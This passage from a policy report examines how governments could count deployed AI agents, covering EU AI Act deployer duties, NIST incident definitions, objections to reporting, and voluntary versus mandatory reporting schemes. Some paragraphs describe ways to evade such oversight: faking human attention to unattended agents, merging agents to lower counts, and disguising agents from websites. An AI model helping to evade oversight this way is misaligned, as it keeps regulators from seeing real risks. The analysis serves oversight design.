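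The European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of deployers' duties, lists the same six-month minimum for keeping logs. Deployers must also monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and tell affected workers when the system is used in the workplace. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a law firm's copy of the provision, shows that deployers need to keep only the logs under their control and that police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data when they report incidents.

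These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the law, says that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

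None of the three articles requires anyone to add up the logs and publish a count. Public authorities that use high-risk systems must register them in an EU database. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by another law firm, Steptoe, explains that some systems exempt from the high-risk rules must still be registered, though with less information. Like the AI Agent Index, a count of entries would not show how many copies of each system are running, because a system needs only one entry.

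In the United States, the federal work most relevant to counting agents is on voluntary standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for government and industry, asked companies for comments on agent security, and one of its centres was preparing a paper on agents' identity and authorisation. In its reply in March, Anthropic (2026) urged NIST to work towards shared definitions and metrics and to encourage more companies to publish data on how people use agents. Those measures would help with the first step of a public estimate, but they wouldn't require anyone to report.

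Anthropic also pointed out a gap in NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident that would affect any count of incidents. The definition centres on events that occur "without lawful authority" and threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. If an agent misreads a request and deletes far more emails than its user wanted, a firm might reasonably not report it as an incident, because the agent had permission to delete them. The seven examples in NIST's incident response guidance all begin with an attacker. A reporting duty that copied this definition would leave out many of the mistakes that agents make within their permissions.

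California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. It also provides for an anonymised annual report on these incidents, starting in 2027. This could produce a count of incidents, but not of the agents that ran without an incident.

The UK trial with the financial authorities that Stein describes produced a count of tools but didn't require firms to keep records or report anything. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* recommended that government agencies go further and work directly with developers to study how agents behave and how people interact with them.

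### Objections to reporting

Companies may object that the figures are trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a bank's sudden purchase of 10,000 trading agents, for example. Publishing only totals, after a delay of several months, would remove most of that risk, except where one company accounts for most of a total.

Surveillance is a more serious concern. If a clerk does most of her work through an agent, the agent's log is nearly a log of her day. Even if the regulator collected figures only for groups, as Young proposes for companies' own measurements, employers would have the detailed records and could use them to judge their staff.

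A central database would also put all this information in one place. A list of firms whose agents hold permanent bank tokens would be very useful to thieves, and a government could use the database to watch companies it disliked. Firms could keep their logs and send the regulator only totals, but then the regulator couldn't tell when two firms had reported the same agent. As a compromise, firms could send a random code for each agent, without any keys or account numbers, and the regulator could delete the codes after removing the duplicates.

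Anthropic raises a related worry about agents that identify themselves to websites. If companies that manage web traffic use this information to block agents or charge them for access, developers will have a reason to disguise their agents, and honest developers will be at a disadvantage. Anthropic sells agents that browse the web, so it has an interest in keeping access cheap. But the incentive is real, and disguised agents would make any count that relies on identifiers too low.

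Firms may also change their behaviour to improve a figure without making anything safer. If agents that run for more than 24 hours without human input attract extra inspections, the wholesaler could have someone press a key every morning. The official number of unattended agents would fall, even though nobody was reading their work. Firms could also merge ten agents into one with all ten sets of permissions, which would reduce the count but increase the damage a single mistake could do. Audits can catch some of this. Keeping the statistics separate from penalties would also help, because firms have less reason to distort answers that can't be used against them.

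The hardest objection to answer is that people can run open models themselves. Reporting by model providers would miss agents built on these models, and if it became burdensome, some firms might switch to open models to avoid it. Requiring deployers to report would cover firms that obey the law. Banks and other services could report the agents that reach them, and companies that rent out computers might notice very large deployments. All of these methods could still miss a person running a few agents on a home computer, so a public estimate should state that it leaves such agents out.

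### Voluntary, confidential or mandatory

Companies and governments have tried three broad approaches to reporting, though not all of them with agents:

| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | Anthropic's count of 30,000 internal agents | It is quick, and companies can try out definitions | Each company chooses what to count and when to stop |
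| Confidential assessment | METR's review of four AI companies | Assessors see evidence that companies won't publish | The public can't check the results, and companies can withdraw |
| Mandatory reporting | Large traders' reports to the US futures regulator | It includes companies that would rather not take part | It is slow to set up, and firms may adapt to the rules |

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, runs a reporting system that is both mandatory and confidential. It can identify traders above a certain size, so it can add up one trader's holdings across several brokers without double counting. It publishes weekly totals, but only for markets with at least 20 such traders. A similar system for agents could avoid double counting and publish regular totals, although the same minimum would hide the rarest uses.

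Anthropic told NIST that governments should put measurement and information-sharing ahead of technical mandates, because agents are changing too quickly for fixed designs. This is a good argument against a law that prescribes how an agent must ask for approval, but a weaker one against a duty to report how many agents can make payments, since a firm can count its agents however it builds them. Anthropic also accepted that regulators might include "measurement expectations" in their rules where appropriate.

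Voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough for a national estimate. Firms with good records and few problems have the most reason to take part, and nobody can calculate a margin of error for the firms that don't. But a mandatory system that starts with a poor definition could collect useless numbers for years, and the EU's postponement shows that a reporting duty may be delayed if it is imposed before the standards it needs are ready.

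It would be sensible to test the definitions first with a few dozen volunteers, including banks and software companies, and have inspectors check their answers. The government could then require large deployers to report a few figures each year, such as the number of agents that can make payments without a person's approval. Smaller firms like the wholesaler could answer a short survey if they were in that year's random sample, and wouldn't have to send anyone their logs.
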